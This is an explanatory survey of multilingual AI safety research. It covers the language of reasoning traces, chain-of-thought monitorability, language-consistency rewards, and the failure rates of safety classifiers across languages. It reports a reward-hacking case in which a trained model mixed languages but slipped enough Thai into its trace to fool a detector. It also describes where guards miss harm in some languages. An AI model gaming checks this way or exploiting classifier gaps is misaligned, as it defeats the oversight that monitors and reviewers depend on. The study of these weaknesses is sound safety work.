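Latent English also doesn't seem to explain why the assistant version of Llama 2 answers in the wrong language so much more often than the base version. If it did, the training that turns a base model into an assistant should increase latent English. Bayazit and colleagues expected such a shift toward English when they compared base and assistant versions of newer models, but they found almost none. They did not make this comparison for Llama 2, so the two results together are only suggestive.

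Latent English may still influence which language appears when something goes wrong, as in Llama 3 8B's faulty replies, where English remained. This fits Anthropic's finding that shared features raise the scores of English words most directly, so words in other languages need additional features to outscore them. It also fits the weakened language process described in *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, which would allow the model's default language to appear in its output. In a model such as LLM-jp, that default might be Japanese.

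A latent language could affect the content of a reply more than its language. Zhong and colleagues asked questions whose answers differ between cultures, such as the month the school year starts, which is April in Japan. The middle layers favored the answer from the latent language's culture, and later layers shifted toward the answer that fits the target language. The set of questions was small. If the later layers fail to make this correction, a reply in perfect Japanese could give the month American schools start, and a check of the output language would not catch the error.

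## In which language do reasoning models reason, and who can follow it?

In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a 2025 reasoning model from Alibaba, an Arabic word problem and told it to think and answer in Arabic. Its reasoning trace, which begins "Okay, let's see", is in English, but its answer is in Arabic. None of the model's traces for Arabic problems were in Arabic at any difficulty level in the study.

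An English trace is ordinary text that anyone with access can read, unlike the English words in a model's middle layers. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring traces for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. But the language of a trace determines who can monitor it.

### A reward that ignores the trace

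Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a problem, each with a reasoning trace and an answer, and a program rewards the replies whose answers match the known solution. Training then makes the rewarded replies more likely, including their traces. If the reward depends only on the answer, a correct answer gets the same reward whether the trace is in English or Thai.

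The language of the traces can still change a lot. Suppose a model starts with half its traces in Thai and half in English, and solves 30% of problems when it reasons in Thai and 40% when it reasons in English. If each round of training simply copies the mix of languages among the correct replies, the ratio of English to Thai traces grows by a third every time:

English traces / Thai traces after n rounds = (4/3)^n

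After ten rounds the ratio is almost 18 to 1, so about 95% of traces are in English, although nobody rewarded English.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, observed such a shift in real training. They fine-tuned two small Qwen3 base models on example reasoning traces, including 10,000 each in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The smaller model then wrote 59% to 97% of its reasoning steps in the language of the question, depending on the language. When they next trained it with rewards only for correct answers, that share fell to between 0% and 3%. Accuracy rose in all five languages, for example from 21% to 35% in Korean.

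### What the 2025 studies found

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, mixed languages in its reasoning traces. DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency, which reduced the mixing but also lowered the model's performance. Xie and colleagues (2025), however, found that replies to logic puzzles were more often correct when they didn't mix languages.

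Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the question in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* by testing DeepSeek-R1, smaller models distilled from it (trained to imitate its output) and several others. One test used puzzles in which the model must work out from islanders' statements who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. Adding islanders makes the puzzle harder. The other test used exam questions in 15 languages.

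The traces mixed languages most when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. One distilled model reasoned about Arabic puzzles in a mixture of Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. The final answers were mostly in the language of the question. Wang, Lange and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards or corrects only the final answer, not the trace.

The researchers measured mixing by identifying the language of each line and computing the entropy of the languages in a trace, which is zero for a trace in one language and rises with mixing. In the largest distilled model, entropy averaged 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. Low entropy doesn't mean that the user can read the trace, because a trace entirely in English has zero entropy even when the question is in Arabic.

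Questions in science and mathematics also led to more language mixing than those in the humanities, although neither group was clearly harder, judging by the models' accuracy. The distilled models mixed languages more than the ordinary models they were built on. On the puzzles, the largest distilled model had an entropy of 0.23, compared with 0.07 for its Llama base model. Wang, Lange and colleagues suspect that the distillation data were mostly in English and Chinese, but DeepSeek has not published the data's language mix.

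The best evidence on accuracy comes from an experiment in which software blocked all tokens outside a chosen script while a model wrote its reasoning trace, then lifted the restriction for the answer. On Hindi puzzles, switching the trace to Latin letters raised accuracy by 44% to 115%. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, reasoning in the language's own script always gave the lowest accuracy. The puzzles and models were the same in each condition, so the difference must come from the restriction on the trace. The experiment controlled only the script, so it can't separate the effect of English from that of other languages written in Latin letters.

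### Harder problems, fewer traces in the requested language

Shafique and Marchisio looked more closely at difficulty, using PolyMath, a set of mathematics problems in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. Its four levels run from school mathematics to olympiad and frontier problems. Every prompt told the model to reason and answer in the language of the problem. They tested five reasoning models and three ordinary ones, the largest with 30 billion parameters. They measured language consistency, the share of outputs in the requested language, separately for traces and answers.

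They found four patterns in the traces:

| As problems get harder, consistency | Model and language | Traces in the requested language |
|---|---|---|
| stays high | Phi-4-mini-reasoning, English | about 100% at every level |
| stays low | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, Arabic | 0% at every level |
| falls gradually | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Russian | 97% at the easiest level, 87% at the hardest |
| falls abruptly | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Telugu | 99% at the easiest level, 12% at the next |

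The answers can change language too. On Chinese problems, 77.6% of OLMo-3-7B-Think's answers were in Chinese at the easiest difficulty level, but only 13.9% were at the next. Its reasoning traces were rarely in Chinese at any level (11% on average).

Shafique and Marchisio call a fall of at least 30 points from one level to the next a breakdown. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B broke down in five of the eight languages, in both traces and answers. OLMo's answers broke down in six languages. Its traces had no breakdowns, but in six of the languages only 0.4% to 11% of them were in the requested language, so they had little room to fall. The three ordinary models had no breakdowns on the same problems, so errors in language detection probably don't explain most of the drops.

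Some models solved more problems at the harder level. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 4.5% of Swahili problems right at the easiest level and 35.7% at the next, as the share of its traces in Swahili fell from 89.9% to 1.9% and the share of its answers in Swahili fell from 85.3% to 1.6%. Its accuracy also rose from 22.9% to 41.9% in Telugu and from 47.5% to 50.9% in Bengali, and its language consistency again collapsed.

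This is probably because the model reasons better in its dominant language. The comparison alone can't prove this, since each level contains different problems. School problems like the one about duck eggs may also require more understanding of Swahili than harder problems that are mostly formulas. But the experiment that restricted the script used the same puzzles throughout, and its results support the same explanation.

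Shafique and Marchisio tested whether two models would keep their answers in the user's language when they could reason in any language. They removed the instruction about the trace and kept the one about the answer. At the hardest level, the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were less than 90% consistent in six of the eight languages, as before. For Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the number of such languages rose from six to seven. Average accuracy hardly changed in either model.

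Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking managed this separation best. At the hardest level, at least 90% of its answers were in the requested language for each of the eight languages, although it often reasoned in English or Chinese. It was also the most accurate of the eight models.

Companies often quantize a trained model, storing its weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, and this can change the language of its traces. One quantization method, GPTQ, raised OLMo's share of Chinese traces from 11% to 44% and lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's share of Russian traces from 89% to 61%. Average accuracy fell by only 2 to 3 points, so a company that checks only accuracy might not notice that its reviewers now get traces in another language.

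### Readable traces, fewer correct answers

Users can force a model to reason in their language, but this usually makes its answers less accurate. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six open reasoning models on 370 mathematics and science questions in 11 languages. The models often didn't reason in the language they were asked to use. A distilled DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters nearly always reasoned in English when asked to reason in French about competition problems. When asked for Japanese, even for Japanese questions, it mostly reasoned in Chinese.

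They then started the trace themselves with a sentence in the requested language, along the lines of "By request, I will start thinking in Japanese." This worked much better. The table shows the results for the same distilled model, averaged over the 11 languages.

| Questions | Traces in the requested language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 46% → 98% | 26% → 17% |
| Graduate-level science | 42% → 97% | 40% → 33% |
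| School mathematics | 94% → 99% | 70% → 72% |

On hard questions, the user gets a readable trace but fewer correct answers. On school mathematics, this model lost no accuracy, although the other five lost some. Training a smaller model further on as few as 100 examples also brought its traces closer to the requested language, but again lowered accuracy.

A user who only wants the answer is better off with the English trace. A student who wants to learn the method, or anyone who wants to check the steps, may prefer a trace in their own language even if the model makes more mistakes in it, since they have a chance of catching them.

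Better training can reduce the cost. *LANG* (2026) reports that prompting raised the language consistency of a small Qwen model's traces from 23.3% to 85.1%, with an 11.3% drop in accuracy. Its own method, which gives the model hints in the user's language during training, made the traces almost entirely consistent and improved reasoning too. Wang, Liu and colleagues instead move the model from English to the other language in steps. They first teach it to write traces in which about 30% of the lines are translated, and then reward it as follows:

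| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| correct, with enough steps in the target language | 1.1 |
| correct, with too few such steps | 1 |
| wrong, but in the right format and not repetitive | 0.1 |
| anything else | 0 |

At first, a reply needs only 10% of its steps in the target language. This threshold rises by 10 points whenever at least 90% of the correct replies meet it, up to 95%. The language bonus is small, so the model gains little by giving up a correct answer to use the right language.

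Here are the results for the larger of the two models on difficult mathematics, in percent, averaged over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai:

| Training | Correct answers | Steps in the question's language | Correct, with at least 90% of steps in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example traces only | 25.0 | 88.9 | 16.6 |
| Then a reward for correct answers | 40.0 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| The same plus a reward for the language of the whole reply | 31.8 | 98.2 | 30.2 |
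| Gradual switch from English | 38.3 | 97.6 | 37.1 |

A simple language reward lowered accuracy by about eight points, while the gradual method lowered it by less than two. When the researchers replaced the rising threshold with a direct reward for every additional step in the target language, the model switched faster but was less accurate throughout training. The loss of accuracy from making a trace readable therefore depends a good deal on the training method. The gradually trained model still did better in English, solving 45% of the same problems, and nobody has tested the method on large commercial models.

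### Thai enough for the detector

A language reward is only as good as the check behind it, and some checks never look at the trace. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes the reward in CURE-Med, a method for medical reasoning in 13 languages:

reward = 0.65 × correctness + 0.30 × language consistency + 0.05 × format

CURE-Med applies the language term of its reward only to the final answer, so a model can reason in English, answer in Swahili and get the full reward.

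*Think Natively* (2025) presents M-Thinker, a method that is stricter in principle. It deducts a point unless both the trace and the answer are in the user's language. It also rewards traces that agree with the model's English reasoning on the same problem, because models usually reason better in English.

When Wang, Liu and colleagues reproduced this method on their own models, the two rewards worked against each other. In one example, the model was asked in Thai for the probability that the reciprocal of a random odd number below 2010 has a finite decimal expansion. It found the correct answer, but its trace switched between Thai, English and Chinese, sometimes within a line. The language detector still classified the trace as Thai with a probability of more than 99.9999%.

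The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model earns a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They argue that the model used its stronger English and Chinese reasoning to earn the agreement reward and included enough Thai to satisfy the detector. The crude check largely worked without the agreement reward, so producing such text probably requires both. M-Thinker was also a competitor to the researchers' own method, and the mixed traces come from their reproduction of it, not from the original models.

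M-Thinker fell behind the gradual method under a stricter measure. When a trace needed only 80% of its steps in the right language, M-Thinker produced correct and consistent replies 38.2% of the time and the gradual method 37.9%. When it needed 95%, M-Thinker's rate dropped to 22.9% and the gradual method's to 34.3%.

Checking each line could lead a model to a different trick, putting a lot of English into one long line and keeping the others in Thai. Wang, Liu and colleagues looked for this in their own model. Its longest lines were longer than those of the other models in most languages, but the detector assigned 97% to 99% of them to the target language, and a separate language model found mixing in less than 2%.

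Software that gives one score to a whole trace can also miss a short passage in another language. For this reason, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, labelled the language of every sentence by hand in about 150 traces per condition. Hand labelling is far too slow for training, but it can test whether an automatic check works.

### Readable to whom?

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) measures monitorability by having a language model grade each reasoning trace from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is how well the person who wrote the prompt could follow the trace without help. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

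A reasoning trace gets a legibility score of 0 if it is in a different language from the prompt, and a 2 if it mixes languages. In one example, the prompt is an English question about the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4, and the trace is a correct solution in German. It scores 0 for legibility because the user may not be able to read it, and 4 for coverage because the reasoning is complete.

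Emmons and colleagues assume the user is the first person to monitor a reply. They consider an unexpected change of language an anomaly that a monitor should flag. But they acknowledge that the rule may not suit translation tasks or models that mostly reason in one language, and that a later version could accept any language with plenty of training text.

Zero is the right score for the English trace about duck eggs if the user speaks Arabic and reads no English. That score is much too low for an English-speaking safety team, which can read this trace but could not read an Arabic one. A language reward that helps the user can therefore make the team's work harder. It would be clearer to report separately whether the user can read a trace and whether the monitor can.

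The scores published so far don't show how often this conflict arises. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, had average legibility scores of 97% to 99.9%, but the standard versions of the benchmarks used are in English. The only foreign language the grader flagged was DeepSeek-R1's occasional Chinese. The same models might score far lower on Arabic questions if they reason about them in English.

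Some products show users a summary instead of the full trace. Emmons and colleagues graded the internal trace, not the summary. A company could keep the trace in English for its monitors and give the user a summary in Arabic. The user would then have to trust that the summary leaves out nothing important.

Mixed traces like the Thai one are hard for both groups to follow. Someone who reads only Thai can't understand the English and Chinese parts, and a company that assigns traces to reviewers by detected language would send this one to a Thai reader.

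Reading a reasoning trace also reveals little about how the model reached its answer unless the answer depends on the trace. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence in *The Reliance Hypothesis* by replacing one word of a trace with its opposite and measuring how far the probability of the original answer fell. They gave four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters the same exam questions in eight languages. On questions that depend mainly on knowledge, such as those about medicine or world religions, the changed word affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, a West African language with little training text.

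Resck and colleagues' explanation is that a model ignores the mistake in its trace if it remembers the answer and follows the trace if it doesn't. Questions in mathematics and logic, which need reasoning in any language, showed no such trend. By their account, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found instead that in mathematics, models relied more on their traces outside English. Only 35% of the Yoruba outputs were valid, compared with 97% of the English ones, and the four models are not specialized reasoning models. Still, the result suggests that on some questions a trace in a less common language is better evidence of how the model reached its answer.

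An automated monitor would have to understand that trace. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 models that judge whether text is safe and found that they had much more trouble with reasoning traces than with prompts or final replies. Its prompts are only in Chinese and English. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that a model can give the same answer in two languages but support it with different claims or steps. A monitor that works well on a model's English traces might therefore read its Yoruba traces less well and also find different reasoning in them. None of these studies measures how much such a monitor would miss.

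## Do output classifiers catch harmful replies in every language?

In one multilingual test, Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta released in 2024, judged 92% of replies correctly but missed 43% of the harmful ones. Neither figure is broken down by language. Among studies that do report results by language, one found almost no difference between English and ten South Asian languages, while another found that some classifiers do little better than chance in Arabic.

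### What goes in and what comes out

An output classifier usually receives both the user's request and the model's reply. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, present a guard from the Chinese company Ant Group that also receives any images and a list of rules. It returns a label and names the rule that the reply breaks:

request + images + reply + rules → safe or unsafe, broken rule

It can also write out its reasoning, rule by rule. Most other guards have a list of harm categories that the developer can't easily change.

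The request matters because the same reply can be harmless after one question and harmful after another. For example, "Yes, that should be enough" is fine as an answer about flour but not about poison. A disturbing request can also get a safe refusal, so the classifier has to judge what help the reply gives, not just detect a dangerous topic.

The guard is itself a language model, so its label is a token with a probability. SingGuard turns the probabilities of the two labels into a confidence:

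confidence in "unsafe" = p(unsafe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

If the probabilities are 0.5 for "unsafe" and 0.3 for "safe", the confidence is 62.5%. If the confidence in its first label is high enough, SingGuard stops there. Otherwise, it reasons through the rules. This approach takes 0.67 seconds per item on average, compared with 7.28 seconds when SingGuard always reasons. Other classifiers flag a text whenever its score passes a threshold such as 50%. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also raises more false alarms.

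### How 92% accuracy can hide a 43% miss rate

Three measures describe a classifier's errors better than accuracy does:

recall = harmful replies flagged / all harmful replies

precision = harmful replies flagged / all replies flagged

false positive rate = harmless replies flagged / all harmless replies

Bai and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on the replies in PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test set. Its accuracy was 92%, its precision 96% and its recall 57%. These three figures fit together only if about 18% of the replies were harmful. Scaled to 10,000 replies, the results look like this:

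| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,767 harmful replies | 1,016 | 751 |
| 8,233 harmless replies | 41 | 8,192 |

The guard misses about 425 of every 1,000 harmful replies. Its accuracy is high because most replies are harmless and it wrongly flags only about 0.5% of those. A program that never flagged anything would be 82% accurate on this test.

Precision depends on how common harmful replies are. Suppose that only one reply in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, and that the guard's recall and false positive rate stay the same. In a million replies, it would catch 575 of the 1,000 harmful ones and flag about 4,900 harmless ones. Only about 10% of flagged replies would be harmful, compared with 96% in the test.

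Here are some other guards on the same replies. The false positive rates follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Guard | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 32% | 95% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 57% | 96% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose (Alibaba) | 71% | 88% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, a general model (OpenAI) | 79% | 62% | 10% |
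| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 85% | 76% | 6% |
| SingGuard 8B | 88% | 79% | 5% |

The two Qwen3Guard rows come from one model. It has a third label, "controversial", which the strict setting counts as unsafe and the loose setting counts as safe. By switching from loose to strict, a company can halve the number of missed replies without retraining, but it will get almost three times as many false alarms.

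Many papers report only the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which can mislead. IBM's Granite Guardian had the best F1 score, 0.97, on the replies in RTP-LX, another multilingual set. But it flagged nearly every reply, and because about 95% of the replies are harmful, a program that labelled all of them unsafe would have had the same score.

Llama Guard 3's low recall may have little to do with language. Its F1 score was 0.70 on English replies from a related test, about the same as its 0.72 on the multilingual replies. But the multilingual score combines all the languages in the set, so it could mask very poor performance in one of them.

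### Small gaps in some tests, large ones in others

In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) report the smallest gaps. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to judge prompts and replies in English and ten South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. Its F1 score for replies was 0.89 in English and averaged 0.88 in the other ten languages, and no language scored more than about 0.015 below English. In six languages that were not in the safety training, the score ranged from 0.78 in Konkani to 0.84 in Nepali.

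The guard did worse on harms tied to local culture, such as those involving caste or religion. Its F1 score for replies averaged 0.82 on these harms and 0.94 on attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules.

Bramhecha and colleagues also report that their guard flagged none of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test that includes prompts that only sound dangerous, but missed 41% of the unsafe ones. The lack of false alarms means very little because only about one prompt in 400 counted as safe. That share follows from the guard's accuracy, which was 100% on safe prompts, 58.57% on unsafe ones and 58.67% overall.

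*HaloGuard*, a family of guards from the American company Astroware, checks only prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that, on average over seven benchmarks, the smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The larger version missed 7.7%, and the paper gives its false positive rate as 4.7% in the results but 3.5% in the abstract. These averages don't show differences between languages, but the developers found language-related errors of both kinds while building the guard. When trained only on English data, it missed far more harmful prompts in translation than in English. When they added translations of only the harmful prompts, the guard learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated a Chinese sentence meaning "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

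Commercial moderation services can fail almost completely in a language. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compared several services on texts from Singapore, where people speak English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil and often mix them. On one benchmark, OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 score of 0.64 for Singlish, the local mixed English, and 0.07 for Tamil. Google's service scored 0.73 on the same Tamil texts, so they were readable enough to classify.

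*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison by language. It tests five open systems on hate speech in eleven languages. The systems are a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a guard for 17 languages. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the test cases. Some cases express hate without a slur or an insult. Others look hateful but aren't, such as those that quote a hateful remark to object to it.

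The table shows the error rates of the two strongest systems in six of the languages, in percent.

| Language | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Hate missed, Qwen3Guard 8B | Hate missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 60.7 | 8.6 | 0.7 |
| Spanish | 30.5 | 63.5 | 9.3 | 4.3 |
| German | 31.0 | 65.4 | 15.9 | 5.5 |
| Mandarin | 23.0 | 61.2 | 24.3 | 5.7 |
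| Arabic | 28.7 | 69.0 | 63.4 | 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9 | 56.7 | 77.1 | 40.0 |

Both guards flagged the fewest harmless cases in Hindi but also missed the most hate there, so false alarm rates alone don't show how well they serve Hindi speakers. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged more harmless cases than in any other language and missed more hate than in any except Hindi.

A threshold can trade one error for the other, so Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system ranks the cases before any threshold applies. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A coin flip gives 0.5. They compared it with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, which is the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases. (The word list gives no scores, so they used balanced accuracy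 for it too.)

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored reliably lower than native speakers, by 6 to 55 points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases hateful, which lowered the score the systems had to match. The best English score was PolyGuard's 0.87, compared with 0.99 for native speakers.

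Averaged over nine languages, the AUC rose from 0.65 for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8B version, but in Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanized Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The older toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the hate in romanized Hindi, although it also flagged 58% of the harmless cases. The guards' high miss rate is therefore a weakness of the guards, not a sign that software can't read romanized Hindi.

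Some gap between the best and worst language will appear by chance. If a classifier has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and the test has 100 cases per language, the expected gap is about 9 points. Sabadin and colleagues therefore estimated the gap that chance alone would produce. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the gap in missed hate was 69 points, compared with about 24 expected by chance. Its gap in false alarms was 11 points, as expected if it treated all the languages equally.

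This is strong evidence of unequal protection against hate speech, but weaker evidence about model replies. The researchers gave each case to the guards as a user's request. The guards were built to judge requests to an assistant under a broad safety policy, which is a different task from moderating hate speech. Nobody knows whether the same guards would miss 77% of harmful instructions in romanized Hindi. The three researchers also run or advise a company that develops the kind of moderation system they argue for, though they did not test its products.

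People who want harmful output can exploit gaps like these, so a classifier's weakness in one language matters even if few of a product's ordinary users speak it.

### Why translated tests mislead

The study that found small gaps and the one that found large gaps used different guards, tasks and sources of test cases. Bramhecha and colleagues used Google Translate to translate an existing, mostly English dataset into the other languages for both training and testing. Their test therefore measures how well the guard handles Google Translate output, the kind of text it was trained on.

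Real users write differently from machine translation. For example, machine translation normally produces Hindi in Devanagari, but many people write it in Latin letters. *HaloGuard* even instructed its translation models never to write Hindi in Latin letters. A guard could do very well on translated Hindi and still fail on Hindi typed in Latin letters.

Translated tests also still describe the harms of the original culture. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) presents a small classifier that covers 100 languages. The larger of its two versions had an average F1 score of 83 to 86 out of 100 on translated tests in 11 languages with little training text. It scored 57 on a set of culturally specific cases that were not translations, and Llama Guard scored 27. These cases also differed from the translated tests in content, so translation can't explain the whole drop.

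These weaknesses tend to make a guard look better than it is, but a bad translation can make it look worse. When Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to translate local comments into Malay and Tamil for training, the classifier got worse, so they dropped the translations. From reading the translations, they suspect that the toxicity was often lost. If this happened in a test set, a threat translated as a mild complaint would still be labeled "harmful", and a guard that correctly let it pass would be scored as having missed it.

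Translations are hard to check automatically in the languages with the fewest alternatives to translation. For *HaloGuard*, a second model checked whether each harmful prompt had kept its meaning in translation. In a trial with Amharic, the main language of Ethiopia's government, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate. The developers switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

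### A Thai question with an English answer

When a model answers in a different language from the prompt, the classifier has to process two languages to judge the exchange. None of these guard studies reports results for mixed-language exchanges, so it is unknown whether guards miss more harm in them.

When a question and its answer are in different languages, a guard may both miss harmful replies and flag harmless ones. An English answer to a Thai question may be easier to judge than a Thai one, since guards are often best in English. But if the guard processes Thai poorly, it may fail to connect an answer like "Yes, that should be enough" to what was asked. A guard trained only on questions and answers in the same language might also treat the mismatch itself as suspicious, much as the early *HaloGuard* did with Chinese script.

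A product that uses a separate guard for each language can also send a reply to the wrong guard. Bramhecha and colleagues trained such single-language guards alongside their multilingual one. If the software picks the guard by the language of the question, an English reply to a Tamil question would go to the Tamil guard. Picking the guard by the detected language of the reply would avoid this, except when the reply switches languages partway through.

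The nearest evidence on text that mixes languages comes from tests on prompts rather than replies. Bansal and Mishra tested guards on mixed-language prompts written to provoke harmful replies. The table compares each guard's F1 scores on these prompts with its average over six English tests.

| Guard | English prompts | Mixed-language prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 73 | 53 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 86 | 77 |
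| PolyGuard (larger version) | 89 | 91 |
| CREST (larger version) | 86 | 92 |

Mixing languages lowered the scores of only some guards. But this kind of prompt collection is a poor test for false alarms, and a guard that tends to flag mixed-language text would score well on it. Such a guard might also flag a harmless Korean reply that contains a stray English sentence.

If a long reply switches languages halfway, a guard could also miss harmful content in the language it handles less well. *HaloGuard* splits long prompts into overlapping windows and flags the whole text if any window looks unsafe. With short enough windows, a developer could use the same technique to judge each part of a mixed-language reply separately. But each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm. At a false positive rate of 4.3% per window, the guard would flag a harmless text with four windows about 16% of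 the time if the errors were independent.

### Training the guard in more languages

The most direct remedy is to train the guard on harmful and harmless text in every language. *HaloGuard* needed both, so its developers translated each harmful prompt along with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a request to make a weapon and a question about the law on that weapon. In the final data, which cover 46 languages, script alone no longer indicates harm.

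Training on a few well-chosen languages may be enough. Bansal and Mishra grouped 100 languages by how similarly a multilingual model represents their sentences, then trained on 13 languages spread over the groups. In one experiment, a classifier trained only on Hindi had an F1 score of 83.9 in the related language Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi classifier scored slightly higher than one trained on Sindhi (86.1 against 85.6). All these tests used machine translation, so they may overstate how well the classifiers transfer to text written by native speakers.

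Training on authentic text seems to help a classifier more than training on a large amount of English. Tan and colleagues' classifier had an average F1 score of 80.3 when trained on comments from Singaporean forums, 45.3 when trained on public English safety data, and 81.5 when trained on both. But somebody has to find and label authentic text in each language. Their classifier had almost no training text purely in Tamil, and Tamil remained its weakest language.

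### Translating before classifying

A company can instead translate every reply into English and run an English classifier on the translation. Bansal and Mishra provide a rare direct comparison. On safety cases in Indian languages, annotated to reflect local norms, the larger version of CREST scored 81.8 on the original texts and 84.9 on their English translations. The smaller version gained about as much from translation.

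The full benefit of translation may be larger, because it lets a company use whichever English classifier is best. WalledGuard, a similarly sized English-only classifier, scored 88 on the translations, and PolyGuard scored 91. Most of these other classifiers don't support all the original languages, so they have no scores on the untranslated texts for comparison.

Every reply then has to wait for a translation, which can fail or lose the harmful content the classifier needs to detect. The language models that translated harmful prompts for *HaloGuard*'s training data refused 5% to 20% of them in a typical language, and more in languages with little training text. One model's Yoruba translations often turned into endless repetition. Those translations were from English, while a live system would translate into English, which may be easier. Conventional translation software does not refuse,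 and a system that uses a language model could flag refusals for closer inspection. But if a translation reads smoothly and omits the threat, neither the classifier nor anyone who reads the English will notice.

### Reading the hidden states

The third approach looks for signs of harm in a model's hidden states, which might depend less on the language than the words do. *Qwen-Scope* tests this with sparse autoencoders, the tool that describes a hidden state as a sum of features. The researchers took about 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, half of them toxic, and ran them through two Qwen3 models. They then scored every feature much as in the search for language features, but by how often it is active:

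score = share of toxic texts in which the feature is active − share of clean texts in which it is active

The classifier uses only the top few features of one layer and flags a text if any of them is active on any token. It needs no further training, and a reviewer can see which feature triggered the flag and on which word. On English texts, it reached an F1 score above 0.90 in both models.

The researchers then applied the English features to the other languages without adjustment. The features worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. The larger model did better than the smaller one. When the researchers searched for toxicity features separately in each language, they found the most overlap between related languages, especially European ones, and in the middle layers. This fits the evidence for a shared concept space, but the sharing is clearly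 incomplete.

The scores for other languages are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer did best on the test texts, though a layer chosen without looking at the test results did nearly as well. A more serious limitation is that toxicity is only one kind of harm. Polite, clear instructions for a fraud contain no toxic language, and the experiment doesn't show whether any feature would respond to them. The method also requires access to a model's hidden states and a matching sparse autoencoder, so a company that rents a model can't use it.

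No study compares the three remedies on the same replies. For a language with good machine translation, translating first has the best direct evidence, a gain of about three points. Amharic is difficult for at least two of the remedies, since English toxicity features transfer poorly to it and an automatic check rejected good Amharic translations. Searching for new features in Amharic itself might help. A tenth of the labelled texts, a few hundred per language, kept about 99% of the average performance across the 13 languages, though someone who reads Amharic would still have to label the Amharic examples.

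## What can human reviewers see when they do not read the language?

Software usually selects which replies a human reviewer sees. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for violent content in ChatGPT. Classifiers, reasoning models and other automated systems scan for signs of harm. Trained staff then read the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behavior. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case to investigators. OpenAI notifies the police if a threat to others is imminent and credible.

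If reviewers don't read the language of the reply, information can go missing at every step. Most of the evidence comes from social networks, because European Union law requires the largest ones to publish figures about their moderators.

### Replies that nobody selects

Reviewers' language skills help only with the replies they are sent. If the classifier a company uses to select replies for review did as badly on model replies in romanized Hindi as one guard did in the hate speech tests described above, reviewers would not see most of the harmful ones, even if they all spoke Hindi.

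Some of these misses have simple causes. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) reports interviews with 22 specialists who build language tools or detect harmful content, most of them for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. It gives the example of a Tamil word for nipples that often appears in sexual harassment. Software that cuts words down to their stems turns it into "sprout", so the detector doesn't flag it.

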